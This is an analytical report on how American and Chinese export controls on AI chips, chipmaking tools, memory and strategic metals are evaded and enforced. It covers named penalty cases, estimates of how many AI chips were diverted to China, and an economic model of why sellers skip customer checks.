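A chip factory also needs thousands of small instruments, and these come through ordinary trade channels. Exyte, a German engineering company, helped build a factory for SMIC's Beijing subsidiary. Between March 2021 and March 2022, Exyte's Shanghai office arranged for distributors in China to deliver 884 items to the site, mostly flowmeters and pressure transmitters. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* values them at $2.85 million, or about $3,200 each. None was on the American list of sensitive goods, so they needed a licence only because they were subject to American rules and the recipient was on the Entity List.

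Exyte's staff knew who the end user was but did not realise that a sale from a Chinese distributor to a Chinese customer could need American permission. The company's compliance programme did not cover such sales. A border check could not have caught the violation, because it took place after the goods were already in China. BIS learned of it because Exyte investigated and disclosed the transfers itself. Exyte admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $1.5 million, about half the value of the goods. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) dates the settlement to January 2026.

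Mondaq's *BIS settles with semiconductor equipment manufacturer that exported EAR99 technology* describes a similar case from April 2026. Coastal PVA Technology settled for $1.7 million after selling listed Chinese firms chipmaking equipment that would also normally need no licence. Almost all of BIS's chip-sector cases in the first months of 2026 involved SMIC, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risk. SMIC is the most prominent Chinese buyer of such equipment, and investigators can easily recognise its name on an invoice, so a count of cases can't show how often less famous factories receive the same goods.

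Design software is also a chipmaking tool, and it can reach a customer without passing through customs. Cadence Design Systems, an American supplier, sold to Central South CAD Center, an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Cadence's know-your-customer check had turned up warning signs, but the company did not stop the sales in time. Miller & Chevalier note that BIS faulted Cadence for ignoring circumstances that should have prompted further checks, and for exporting to a second, associated customer after its lawyers had spotted the connection. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

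### Dies made for a hidden customer

A *die* is the piece of silicon, cut from a larger wafer, that carries a chip's circuits. A foundry receives the full layout of every die it makes, but it can't tell from the layout who will own the finished chip.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, has needed American permission to make chips for Huawei since September 2020. In October 2024 Reuters reported that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, had found a TSMC-made die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC informed the US Commerce Department. It also stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because the die matched one that Sophgo had ordered. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

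Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wrote in March 2025 that government sources put the quantity at more than two million dies, all in Huawei's possession. In April, Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of the matching design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. Heim's figure is for dies produced, some of which fail when a packager assembles them into processors. The public can't check the information behind either figure.

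Even the lower figure, two million Ascend dies, is far larger than the number of chips in any of the server cases. The $510 million batch in the Super Micro indictment would have held roughly 14,000 chips at H100 prices, less than a hundredth as many, though an Ascend die is much weaker than an H100. A foundry order can reach this size because chip designers are expected to order in bulk and sell to others, whereas a data-centre company that orders 10,000 servers has to explain where it will put them.

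### What foundries must now check

In January 2025, BIS introduced a due-diligence rule that requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip, the kind that processes data, is a controlled AI chip unless a trusted party shows otherwise. According to Miller & Chevalier, the rule also created lists of approved designers and packagers, a customer-vetting form and reporting duties. A packager encloses the dies and tests the result, so it can check physical facts such as the number of transistors. In the 2025 version, the presumption could generally be lifted for a finished chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors if an approved packager vouched for the count.

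Chinese designers used that exception. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* cites a Financial Times report that they had been obtaining high-performance processors through independent packaging and testing firms, whose assurances were enough for the chips to ship without government approval. Using an exception as written is lawful, so the account does not show that every such shipment broke the rules.

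The rule of 19 November 2026 closed most of this gap. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) quotes the new presumption, which covers logic chips made with 16/14-nanometre or smaller (more advanced) processes if they meet the transistor criteria. Designers based in China, or with a parent there, can no longer rebut it unless they hold approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight note that designers from some friendly countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as "authorised" and need individual approval from BIS.

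TSMC responded by halting some orders from Chinese designers unless they obtain American licences. That leaves them mostly with the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The rule also covers phone and car chips, because a foundry can measure how fine a circuit is more reliably than it can find out what the chip is for. BIS has accepted delays to ordinary products in exchange for a test that customers can't pass by lying about a chip's purpose. A front company in Taiwan or Japan with a concealed Chinese owner might still try to qualify as an authorised designer, so checking ownership now matters more.

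### Memory chips

AI processors need *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. BIS restricted its sale to China in December 2024. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's supply, but stacks of the same model are much alike, and after assembly they are inside a sealed package.

The research firm SemiAnalysis alleged in April 2025 that Huawei had obtained restricted memory through intermediaries. It said that memory Samsung had made in South Korea went through a distributor to firms in Taiwan, which packaged it with a cheap logic chip and shipped it to China, so that it counted as a finished processor rather than as memory. A private firm's allegation is weaker evidence than an admission or a conviction. If the allegation is accurate, the controls failed at product classification, and an inspector who compared the value of the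 memory with that of the modest processor beside it would have had reason to question the shipment.

Ordinary chips are harder to trace than lithography machines, which have few possible buyers and one obvious use. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which opened an inquiry in September 2023, found that American microchips still guide and power Russian weapons despite export controls. Many of these chips are cheap parts that distributors sell in large numbers for all sorts of equipment.

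### China's controls on minerals

For minerals, China imposes the controls, and American companies are among the restricted buyers. Gallium and germanium are used in semiconductors. Gallium is also used in radar, and germanium in fibre-optic cable and infrared equipment. Antimony is used in flame retardants and ammunition. China began requiring export licences for the three metals between August 2023 and September 2024, according to Mining Technology. In December 2024, after Washington widened its chip controls, China banned exports of all three to the United States.

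China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. On 24 November 2026 its commerce ministry extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains that the suspension covers only the second clause of the 2024 notice, which bans exports of the metals and tightens review of graphite exports. The first clause, which forbids exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to American military users or for military purposes, still applies. A further extension is not assured. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if Washington goes ahead with its November chip rule.

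The American and Chinese governments describe the remaining controls differently. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* quotes a 2025 White House fact sheet that promised general licences for American users and called them the "de facto removal" of controls China had imposed since 2023. The Chinese notice that followed suspended only the December 2024 ban and did not mention the earlier licensing rules. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says that general licensing requirements remain. An American civilian buyer can therefore import gallium in December 2026, but the Chinese exporter still needs a licence.

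The military clause is hard to enforce through tracing. A refiner may sell gallium to a wafer maker, which sells wafers to a chip company that supplies both phone makers and radar builders. By then the metal is a thin layer in thousands of devices. China can demand a declaration from the first American buyer, but it has no practical way to trace the metal from there, and American suppliers have little reason to help.

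### The trail in trade statistics

Customs data can show that a country exports more metal than it could have produced, even though nobody can follow a single ingot through several countries. In July 2025 Reuters found that pattern in antimony. The United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, about as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and each had only one smelter, with Mexico's having reopened only that April. Over the same period, both countries entered the top three destinations for Chinese antimony exports.

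Transshipment is the simplest explanation for the surge, and the timing supports it because the surge began when the ban did. The statistics do not identify the companies responsible or prove that any particular cargo was illegal. China's December 2024 notice threatened liability for anyone in any country who passed the restricted goods on to the United States, much as American law covers re-exports of American chips. But a Thai plant that turns Chinese metal into oxide could argue that the product is now Thai. Applied lost with a similar argument about its Korean machines, though that case fell under American law rather than Chinese law.

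The larger China's share of a metal's production, the more likely it is that another country's exports of that metal originated in China. The Straits Times cites US Geological Survey estimates for 2025 that give China 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36% of its mined antimony. If a country with no gallium plant starts exporting newly produced gallium, the metal is almost certainly Chinese, whereas antimony could plausibly have come from somewhere else. Recycling and old stockpiles make the origin of both metals harder to infer, because they let a country export more than it currently produces.

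### Which goods are easiest to trace?

The values below for implanters, instruments and servers are averages from individual cases. The value for dies is SemiAnalysis's estimate of about $500 million in Sophgo orders divided by nearly three million dies. The remaining values are rough 2025 market prices.

| Good | Unit value | Suppliers | Servicing by the maker | Can anyone identify a unit after sale? |
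|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machine | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | ASML only | Constant | Yes, by serial number in a known factory |
| Ion implanter (core modules) | About $2.2m | A few | Regular | Yes, in the same way |
| AI server | About $280,000 | A handful of large builders, many resellers | Optional | Yes, if an inspector checks the hardware and not just the label |
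| Factory instrument | About $3,200 | Many, including local distributors | Little or none | Sometimes, but few sellers keep track |
| High-bandwidth memory stack | Hundreds of dollars | Three main makers | None | With difficulty once it is inside a processor |
| Foundry-made die | About $170 | Very few foundries at advanced levels | None | Design and maker, after someone opens the chip |
| Gallium, germanium, antimony | Tens to thousands of dollars a kilogram | China dominates gallium; others are more spread out | None | No, once a refiner has mixed it |

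Large machines are the easiest to trace, mainly because their owners need the maker after the sale. When an implanter breaks down, its owner needs parts and expertise, and the supplier learns something about the machine's location and condition from every request, whereas a smuggled server can run for years without Nvidia's help. A high price matters less than it seems, since millions of dollars' worth of AI servers have disappeared, as have cheap goods such as gallium and flowmeters.

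Dies are harder to trace than chipmaking tools, because a laboratory can recognise a design years later but must first obtain a finished product. TSMC had already made the Ascend processor's dies by the time TechInsights opened it. Refined metals are the hardest to trace as individual goods. Customs totals can still reveal a large detour, but a small one can't be distinguished from normal changes in trade.

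Parts are harder to trace than whole machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an advanced lithography machine with components salvaged from older ASML equipment and bought on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. The prototype had not yet produced working chips. Neither ASML's sales records nor its service visits would have shown where those components went.

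## How many chips are diverted, and how is the number estimated?

Nobody has counted the controlled AI chips that barred buyers in China have obtained. The most detailed public estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the world's computing power. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If its assumptions are right, there is a 5% chance that the true total is below that interval and a 5% chance that it is above.

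Epoch AI produced the figure by blending two *Monte Carlo models*, one based on known cases of diversion and the other on the market for banned chips inside China. In a Monte Carlo model, a computer repeats a calculation many times, drawing a random value for each uncertain input. This gives a range of results, and the median is the middle one. Both models count only hardware that physically entered China, so they leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

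### From known cases to a total

The case-based model starts from a database of twelve allegations of diversion in 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. The smallest involves a student with six chips in his luggage. Together, the allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The H100e figure is higher because many of the chips were B200s, each equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s.

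Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the total. For Super Micro, the database includes all $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent, or about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The database includes the other 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the unexplained chips are not necessarily in China.

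Epoch AI allows for such doubts case by case. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The lower limit for Super Micro is more than twice the $510 million worth that prosecutors specifically allege went there. Epoch bases that limit on the indictment's allegation that most of the servers Company-1 ordered ended up in China. It then adjusts every case for false or exaggerated reports, counting a median of 80% of the remaining amount as real.

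The last step corrects for undiscovered diversion. Dividing the known amount by the *detection rate*, the share of all diversion that is discovered, gives an estimate of the total. At a median rate of about 25%, the estimate includes about three undiscovered chips for every diverted chip in the known cases.

This simplified example uses single values where the model uses ranges. Super Micro contributes about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed about 55,000 at the midpoints of their ranges. The other ten cases add 30,000, for a total of roughly 190,000 after the case discounts.

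Total ≈ H100e after case discounts × accuracy ÷ detection rate

The accuracy discount reduces 190,000 to 152,000. The result then depends on the detection rate:

| Assumed detection rate | Calculation | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 152,000 ÷ 0.10 | About 1.5 million |
| 25% | 152,000 ÷ 0.25 | About 610,000 |
| 80% | 152,000 ÷ 0.80 | 190,000 |

In the full model, where every input varies, the median is about 530,000 and the 90% interval runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is barely wider than the range in the table, so most of the uncertainty on this side comes from the detection rate.

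### Counting sellers inside China

Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that the United States controls, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. The market-based model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, based on the Wall Street Journal's count of more than 70. For 2025, when journalists published fewer counts, it widens the range to between 20 and 200.

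Sales per dealer are even less certain, with estimates ranging from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The model allows for higher sales between April and July 2025, when the US government was blocking sales of the H20 and Chinese buyers had more reason to look for other sources. The Financial Times reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

The number of dealers and the sales per dealer both have wide ranges, so multiplying them gives an even wider one. Seventy-five dealers selling 1,600 chips each, roughly the middle of both ranges in proportional terms, would move 120,000 chips a year. The two lowest values give fewer than 8,000 chips and the two highest give 1.8 million. The estimate also depends on how closely dealers' sales are assumed to move together. Treating them as independent makes the total look too certain, because good and bad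 years cancel out, while using a single average for all dealers makes the range implausibly wide. Epoch AI combines market-wide variation with separate variation for each dealer.

Some Chinese companies may arrange their own imports without a dealer. The model assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the chips and scales the total up to include the rest. The assumed share is this high partly because all the known cases of diversion involved middlemen. That is weak evidence, since reporters are least likely to hear about schemes run entirely inside one company. The median market-based estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

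### What happens when the two are averaged

Epoch AI calculated its headline figure as a weighted average of draws from the two models, with more weight on the case-based model because indictments list specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the market-based figure, because both models occasionally produce very large totals, and averaging one of those with an ordinary draw raises the result.

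Averaging also narrows the interval. The blend's lower limit of 290,000 is above the lower limits of both models, because an average can only be very low if both draws are low. This narrowing would be sensible if the models' errors were unrelated, but they estimate the same number from overlapping evidence and could both be too high or both be too low. An analyst who didn't know which model to trust could instead pick one at random for each draw, which by a rough calculation would give an interval from about 200,000 to 2 million.

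Five small cases, totaling about 9,000 H100e, appear in the evidence for both models. The overlap may be larger. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips during the H20 ban, and some of those chips may have been in the Super Micro servers that prosecutors later described. Shared evidence doesn't cause double counting in the final figure, because each model estimates the whole total, but it makes the rough agreement between their estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 weaker evidence that they are right.

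### What share of computing power is that?

According to Epoch AI, 660,000 H100e was about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about as much as the American AI company xAI had. It would also be about a third of the computing power inside China, which implies that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100e through lawful imports and domestic production. Diverted chips would then make up about a fifth of China's computing power at the bottom of the interval and more than half at the top.

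Diverted chips make up a smaller share if the total includes rented chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, estimates the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100e, of which roughly a million is in data centres abroad. It estimates diverted chips at 452,000 H100e, which is 16% of that total and 25% of the computing power inside China.

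These shares are already out of date. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, gives more recent data from the same research organisation. The world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, measured in 8-bit operations, the basis of the H100e. The US government has also approved sales of nearly 900,000 chips to Chinese companies since December 2025. If most of those arrive, lawful imports since that date could exceed the median estimate of all chips diverted before then.

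A total in H100e also understates how well the newest diverted chips can run AI agents. The same organisation estimates that Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many simultaneous requests as an H200 when running agents, although its advantage in raw 8-bit speed is far smaller.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Both later studies build on this estimate, which comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute.

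Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes into China. In the first, front companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers abroad and Chinese dealers sell them on. In the second, between one and ten real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert at least 40% of them. They gave a 75% probability to the dealer route alone, 20% to both routes together and 5% to their whole framework being wrong. The cloud route now looks more important than they estimated, because the allegations against Megaspeed and Company-1 resemble it and dominate the later database, although much of the alleged volume dates from 2025.

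A separate check of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips and servers. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. Some of the listings were probably fake, and the largest deals would not appear on such sites, so the search is better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

ChinaTalk added a Monte Carlo estimate of 312,000 H100 equivalents for 2025 to the 2024 figure. The same simulation had given 240,000 before the Super Micro indictment appeared. The combined total of 452,000 counts the 140,000 chips from 2024 as 140,000 H100 equivalents, although Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third of them were A100s, each worth less than a third of an H100. Its interval adds together the two years' lower limits, and likewise their upper limits, which overstates the uncertainty unless the errors in both years are in the same direction.

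The table gives medians and 90% intervals, in thousands, compiled by Epoch AI. The yearly medians don't add up exactly to the median for the whole period.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (thousands) | H100e (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | 2024 | 136 (17–772) | 103 (13–599) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169 (66–440) | 159 (64–419) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216 (123–388) | 312 (176–565) |
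| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280 (110–751) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| CNAS for 2024 plus ChinaTalk for 2025 | Through 2025 | 378 (191–1,012) | 452 (194–1,345) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466 (211–1,086) | 663 (294–1,593) |

For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more computing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), because it assumes that about half of the chips were B200s or the later B300s. This mix also explains why its H100e estimate tripled between 2024 and 2025 while its chip count rose by only two-thirds.

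Agreement among the three estimates is weak confirmation, since one uses the CNAS total and another uses the CNAS assumptions about dealers. ChinaTalk also cites a companion article that estimated all of China's computing power from the needs of Chinese AI models and likewise reached 2.8 million H100e. But the estimate for rented chips alone ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million, so the total could be right even if the figure for diverted chips were badly wrong.

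### Figures that are harder to compare

Some estimates are higher. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. The 466,000 chips in the table would draw less than half a gigawatt at 1,000 watts each, the rating of a B200. Later shipments might explain part of the gap, as might cooling and other equipment if SemiAnalysis included them. It has not published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it did. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, credits Epoch with an estimate of about two million chips for 2024 and 2025, nearly twice the upper limit in the April report.

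The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, uses a figure of 276,000 diverted chips for 2026, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). The institute assumes that 4% of the chips American companies planned to make will be diverted, but nobody has measured the number.

In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, an Nvidia spokesperson puts diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". It is unclear from the quotation what the percentage is a share of. If it is a share of all Nvidia's chips, the true diversion rate could still be 3% if only about a sixth of diverted chips had featured in a court case.

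### How sound is the detection rate?

Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these closer comparisons than drug smuggling because diversion involves some financial fraud. It also assumes a higher rate than for some other illicit trades, since catching a repeat offender can expose earlier transactions. The Super Micro indictment, which covers two years of alleged sales, fits that reasoning. But one difference from tax evasion points to a lower rate. A tax office can demand records from taxpayers, while Grunewald and Fist cite reports that Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit BIS's investigations in China.

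A large smuggling scheme involves more payments and witnesses than a small one, so investigators have probably found a larger share of the diverted chips than of the schemes.

The report also gives two different ranges for the rate. The main text has 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, and a note has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The note's figures are more consistent with each other, because limits of 10% and 60% produce a median of 24.5% if halving and doubling the rate are equally plausible, as in the lognormal distributions that the model uses for dealers. The note may describe the calculation that Epoch ran. In the simplified example, a rate of 60% gives about 250,000 H100e, compared with 190,000 at 80%, so the discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the estimate.

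Using a fixed detection rate also exaggerates the effect of each new discovery. If the Super Micro scheme had never been found, the example would start from about 84,000 H100e, and a 25% detection rate would give a total of 270,000 instead of 610,000. Finding the scheme adds its own chips and three times as many hypothetical undetected ones, although a discovery that large is also evidence that investigators catch more than a quarter of diversion. A better model would raise the detection rate when a very large case is found.

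Delays in disclosure, however, raise the estimate. Earthmade's alleged shipments of 2023 and 2024 became public in October 2026, months after the database closed in April. The database's total should therefore be divided by the share of diversion that had surfaced by April, which is lower than the share that will eventually surface.

Epoch AI nevertheless calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. In the simplified example, that is true only if less than about half of all diversion was discovered. The claim is reasonable, but with an upper limit of 60% or 80% on the detection rate, a smaller total is more plausible than "almost certain" suggests.

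### Which data would narrow the range?

An independent count of Megaspeed's chips would immediately narrow the estimate. With a 25% detection rate, the example gives about 430,000 H100e if none of the missing chips went to China and about 790,000 if all of them did. Evidence at the Super Micro trial, due in March 2027, could also narrow the estimate. If only the $510 million batch reached China, the example's total falls to about 360,000 H100e.

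Neither would replace the borrowed detection rate, but inspectors could do so by choosing exported chips at random and checking whether each was still with its declared user. Multiplying the missing share by the number sold would give an upper limit on diversion from that group of buyers. Inspectors would still have to investigate the missing chips, because some might have broken or been moved lawfully.

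Investigators could test the rate directly if they had serial numbers from a representative sample of diverted chips in China. They could then check how many of the chips belonged to schemes they already knew about, and a share of one quarter would support the present assumption. Observations of this kind have so far covered very few chips. The security firm Lava identified 32 B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, but could not establish where they were physically located.

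Public records capture very little of the trade in diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit research group, searched Chinese procurement documents and found 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought over about six months. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, around half of one percent of Company-1's spending. C4ADS believes the true volume is almost certainly higher. Some entries for valuable shipments also lacked weights or freight and insurance costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

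BIS has required licences for five more countries since November 2026, which should produce better records of who buys chips there. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia have imported far more AI chips than the size of their economies would suggest. Analysts can't distinguish diversion from lawful rental using import figures alone, so they would need to match the licensed quantities with the serial numbers of machines still on site.

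## Why do sellers and agencies miss diversion?

American law punishes sellers that knowingly supply someone evading export controls, but it rarely requires them to check whether a customer is doing so. Checking costs money and sometimes loses the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is supposed to catch what sellers miss, has a small staff and relies on foreign governments that enforce their own laws.

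### What counts as knowing

Under the *knowledge standard*, a seller is liable if it knew of a violation or had "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) quotes this wording from the regulations. Officials may infer such awareness if the seller consciously disregarded or deliberately avoided facts. The definition predates the chip rules, and BIS quoted nearly the same words in a 2004 notice.

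A company that exports without a required licence can face a civil penalty even if it misread the rules, as Applied Materials did. The seller's knowledge matters most when its own sale looked lawful and someone later diverted the goods, which is how most of the AI chip cases begin.

BIS's know-your-customer guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, says that if nothing about an order is suspicious, the seller may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. A suspicious circumstance, or "red flag", creates a duty to ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination. If the answers don't resolve the suspicion, the seller should refuse the order or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it knew.

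The guidance lists 29 warning signs. Many could apply to any export: for example, a customer with little business background, a buyer who declines routine installation, or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Others are specific to chips and chipmaking, such as an order from a distributor when the seller can't tell who will finally own or use the goods. Under the newest sign, a seller that knows a listed party owns part of a customer must find out how large the stake is, but BIS suspended that sign in November 2025 along with the Affiliates Rule.

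Since liability depends on what a seller knows, a seller could try to know less, but BIS tells firms, "Do not self-blind". A firm that tells its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the destination gains no protection, and BIS usually treats such a policy as making the violation worse.

The Cadence case shows that BIS can combine what employees in different departments know and count it as the company's knowledge. Finance staff had noted that the customer, an alias of a listed Chinese military university, had no internet presence and no credit history they could find. Technical staff had installed hardware at the university. According to NYU, BIS combined these facts although nobody alleged that Cadence's one-person trade compliance team knew any of them. Cadence had asked the customer for a letter of assurance in January 2019, but this did not reduce the $140 million penalty.

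### Why liability weakens with each resale

A server builder can learn very little about the end user from a distributor's bulk order. Most warning signs appear at the last sale, where a reseller deals with the buyer directly. The builder is liable only for what its own people knew or avoided knowing, so each extra firm in the chain makes a case against the builder harder to prove.

For example, the complaint against ALX Solutions, which Morrison Foerster summarise, alleges that the company took the mismatched payments, described controlled chips as low-technology goods and named freight forwarders as the final recipients. All of this was in ALX's own records, which its American supplier would not normally see. But the supplier could have noticed that ALX's founders set up the company 20 days after the licence requirement for those chips began.

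To build a case against a foreign reseller, BIS needs the reseller's records and perhaps a visit. Avellar and Grunewald warn that getting these may be impractical without an agreement with the reseller's government. They conclude that checking export documents mainly helps confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to barred buyers. BIS can therefore most easily punish these companies, even though they know least about the end user.

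A seller also has a reason not to investigate where its goods go after the sale. The regulations forbid a firm from servicing or transferring goods once it knows that a violation has occurred in connection with them. A server maker that traces its machines to a barred buyer must stop supporting them and loses the income from the support contract.

### When not looking is the cheaper course

Suppose a reseller receives an order for $10 million of servers. The numbers below are invented, except for the detection rate, which is Epoch AI's median, and the penalty, which is twice the value of the goods, the maximum that BIS applied to Applied Materials.

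- *p*, the chance that the customer is an evader: 10%
- *d*, the detection rate: 25%
- *k*, the chance that the government can prove the seller knew, once the diversion comes to light: 10%
- *F*, the penalty: $20 million
- *c*, the cost of a proper check: $50,000
- *a*, the share of evaders that a proper check catches: 80%
- *M*, the seller's margin on the order: $1 million

The seller refuses the order if the check exposes an evader. If the check misses one, the seller acted in good faith and pays no penalty. Checking then pays only if

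p × d × k × F > c + p × a × M

The left side is the expected penalty the seller avoids by checking, $50,000. The right side is the cost of the check plus the profit lost on refused orders, or $50,000 + $80,000 = $130,000. Not checking is therefore $80,000 cheaper. Most of the cost of checking is the lost profit, so cheaper screening software alone would not change the result.

The calculation changes if the seller has noticed a red flag. The chance that the customer is an evader might then be 50% and the chance of proving knowledge 60%. The expected penalty rises to $1.5 million, more than the whole margin, while checking costs $450,000. A seller that sees a red flag is therefore better off financially if it investigates, but it does better still if it never sees one. The ban on self-blinding targets this incentive, but it is hard to enforce because there is no record of the questions a seller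 didn't ask.

Suppose the law requires a check on every order of this size, and auditors open one file in ten and fine the seller $1.5 million if the check is missing. Skipping the check then costs the seller an expected $150,000 more, whether or not the customer is an evader. The table also includes a cheap alternative, a signed statement from the customer, which costs $5,000, detects no evaders and halves the chance of proving that the seller knew about the diversion.

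| What the seller does | Expected profit, knowledge standard only | Expected profit, audited duty to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $950,000 | $800,000 |
| Collects a signed statement | $970,000 | $820,000 |
| Makes a proper check | $870,000 | $870,000 |

Under the knowledge standard alone, relying on a signed statement is the seller's most profitable choice. The duty makes a proper check the best choice only if auditors reject a bare statement. If they accept it, the seller still earns $970,000 without a proper check, and the duty only adds paperwork.

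The result also depends on where the seller is in the chain and how much it can lose. For a designer two sales further back, the chance of proving knowledge might be 1%, which cuts the expected penalty to $5,000. A large exporter that could lose its export privileges faces a much bigger loss. If that loss were $200 million, the expected penalty in the first example would be $500,000, and checking would easily be worth the cost. Penalties hardly affect the choice of a small front company, because it can close down before anyone fines it.

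### Does the model fit the record?

Past penalties were small enough to make the reseller's indifference plausible. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* puts all civil and criminal penalties for export violations at about $16 million in 2024, a year in which Company-1 was buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers. The total for 2025 was about $324 million, but Cadence alone accounted for more than 40% of that, so a typical seller's risk has risen much less than the total.

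Sellers have also relied on customers' documents, as the model predicts. Cadence asked for a letter of assurance, and the leases in the Super Micro case, which prosecutors say were false, served the same purpose. In that case, people who stood to gain from the sales also allegedly interfered with the company's own checks. The model leaves out this problem because it treats a company as one decision-maker. A sales manager may earn credit for an order this year, while the company pays any penalty years later.

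Cadence also fits less well because the company could have stayed ignorant without anyone deciding that it should. The facts were spread across departments, and one officer was responsible for export controls.

In Megaspeed's case, a warning came from outside the seller. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments say that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the following month. An official inquiry makes diversion seem more likely and raises the chance of later proving that the seller knew, so even a purely self-interested seller would stop at that point. The dates don't show that Nvidia had ignored earlier signs. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that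 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its client. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Some companies do report problems. Nvidia and Super Micro are said to have reported the Thai-customer order, and Exyte disclosed violations that BIS might never have found. Large companies that expect to keep exporting for years have more to lose than the reseller in the example. Court records also overstate how often sellers fail, because an order that a compliance officer quietly refuses seldom becomes a case.

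### The suppliers' side

Suppliers can fairly say that the warning signs also fit many honest customers. In a boom, new cloud companies with short histories place very large orders, and some take delivery through forwarders in Singapore, as is normal in regional trade. In the invented example, nine out of ten customers are honest, and each of them has to wait for the check. A seller that checks thoroughly while its rivals don't may lose honest customers as well as diverters. Requiring every seller to check removes that disadvantage, so careful firms have some reason to support such a rule.

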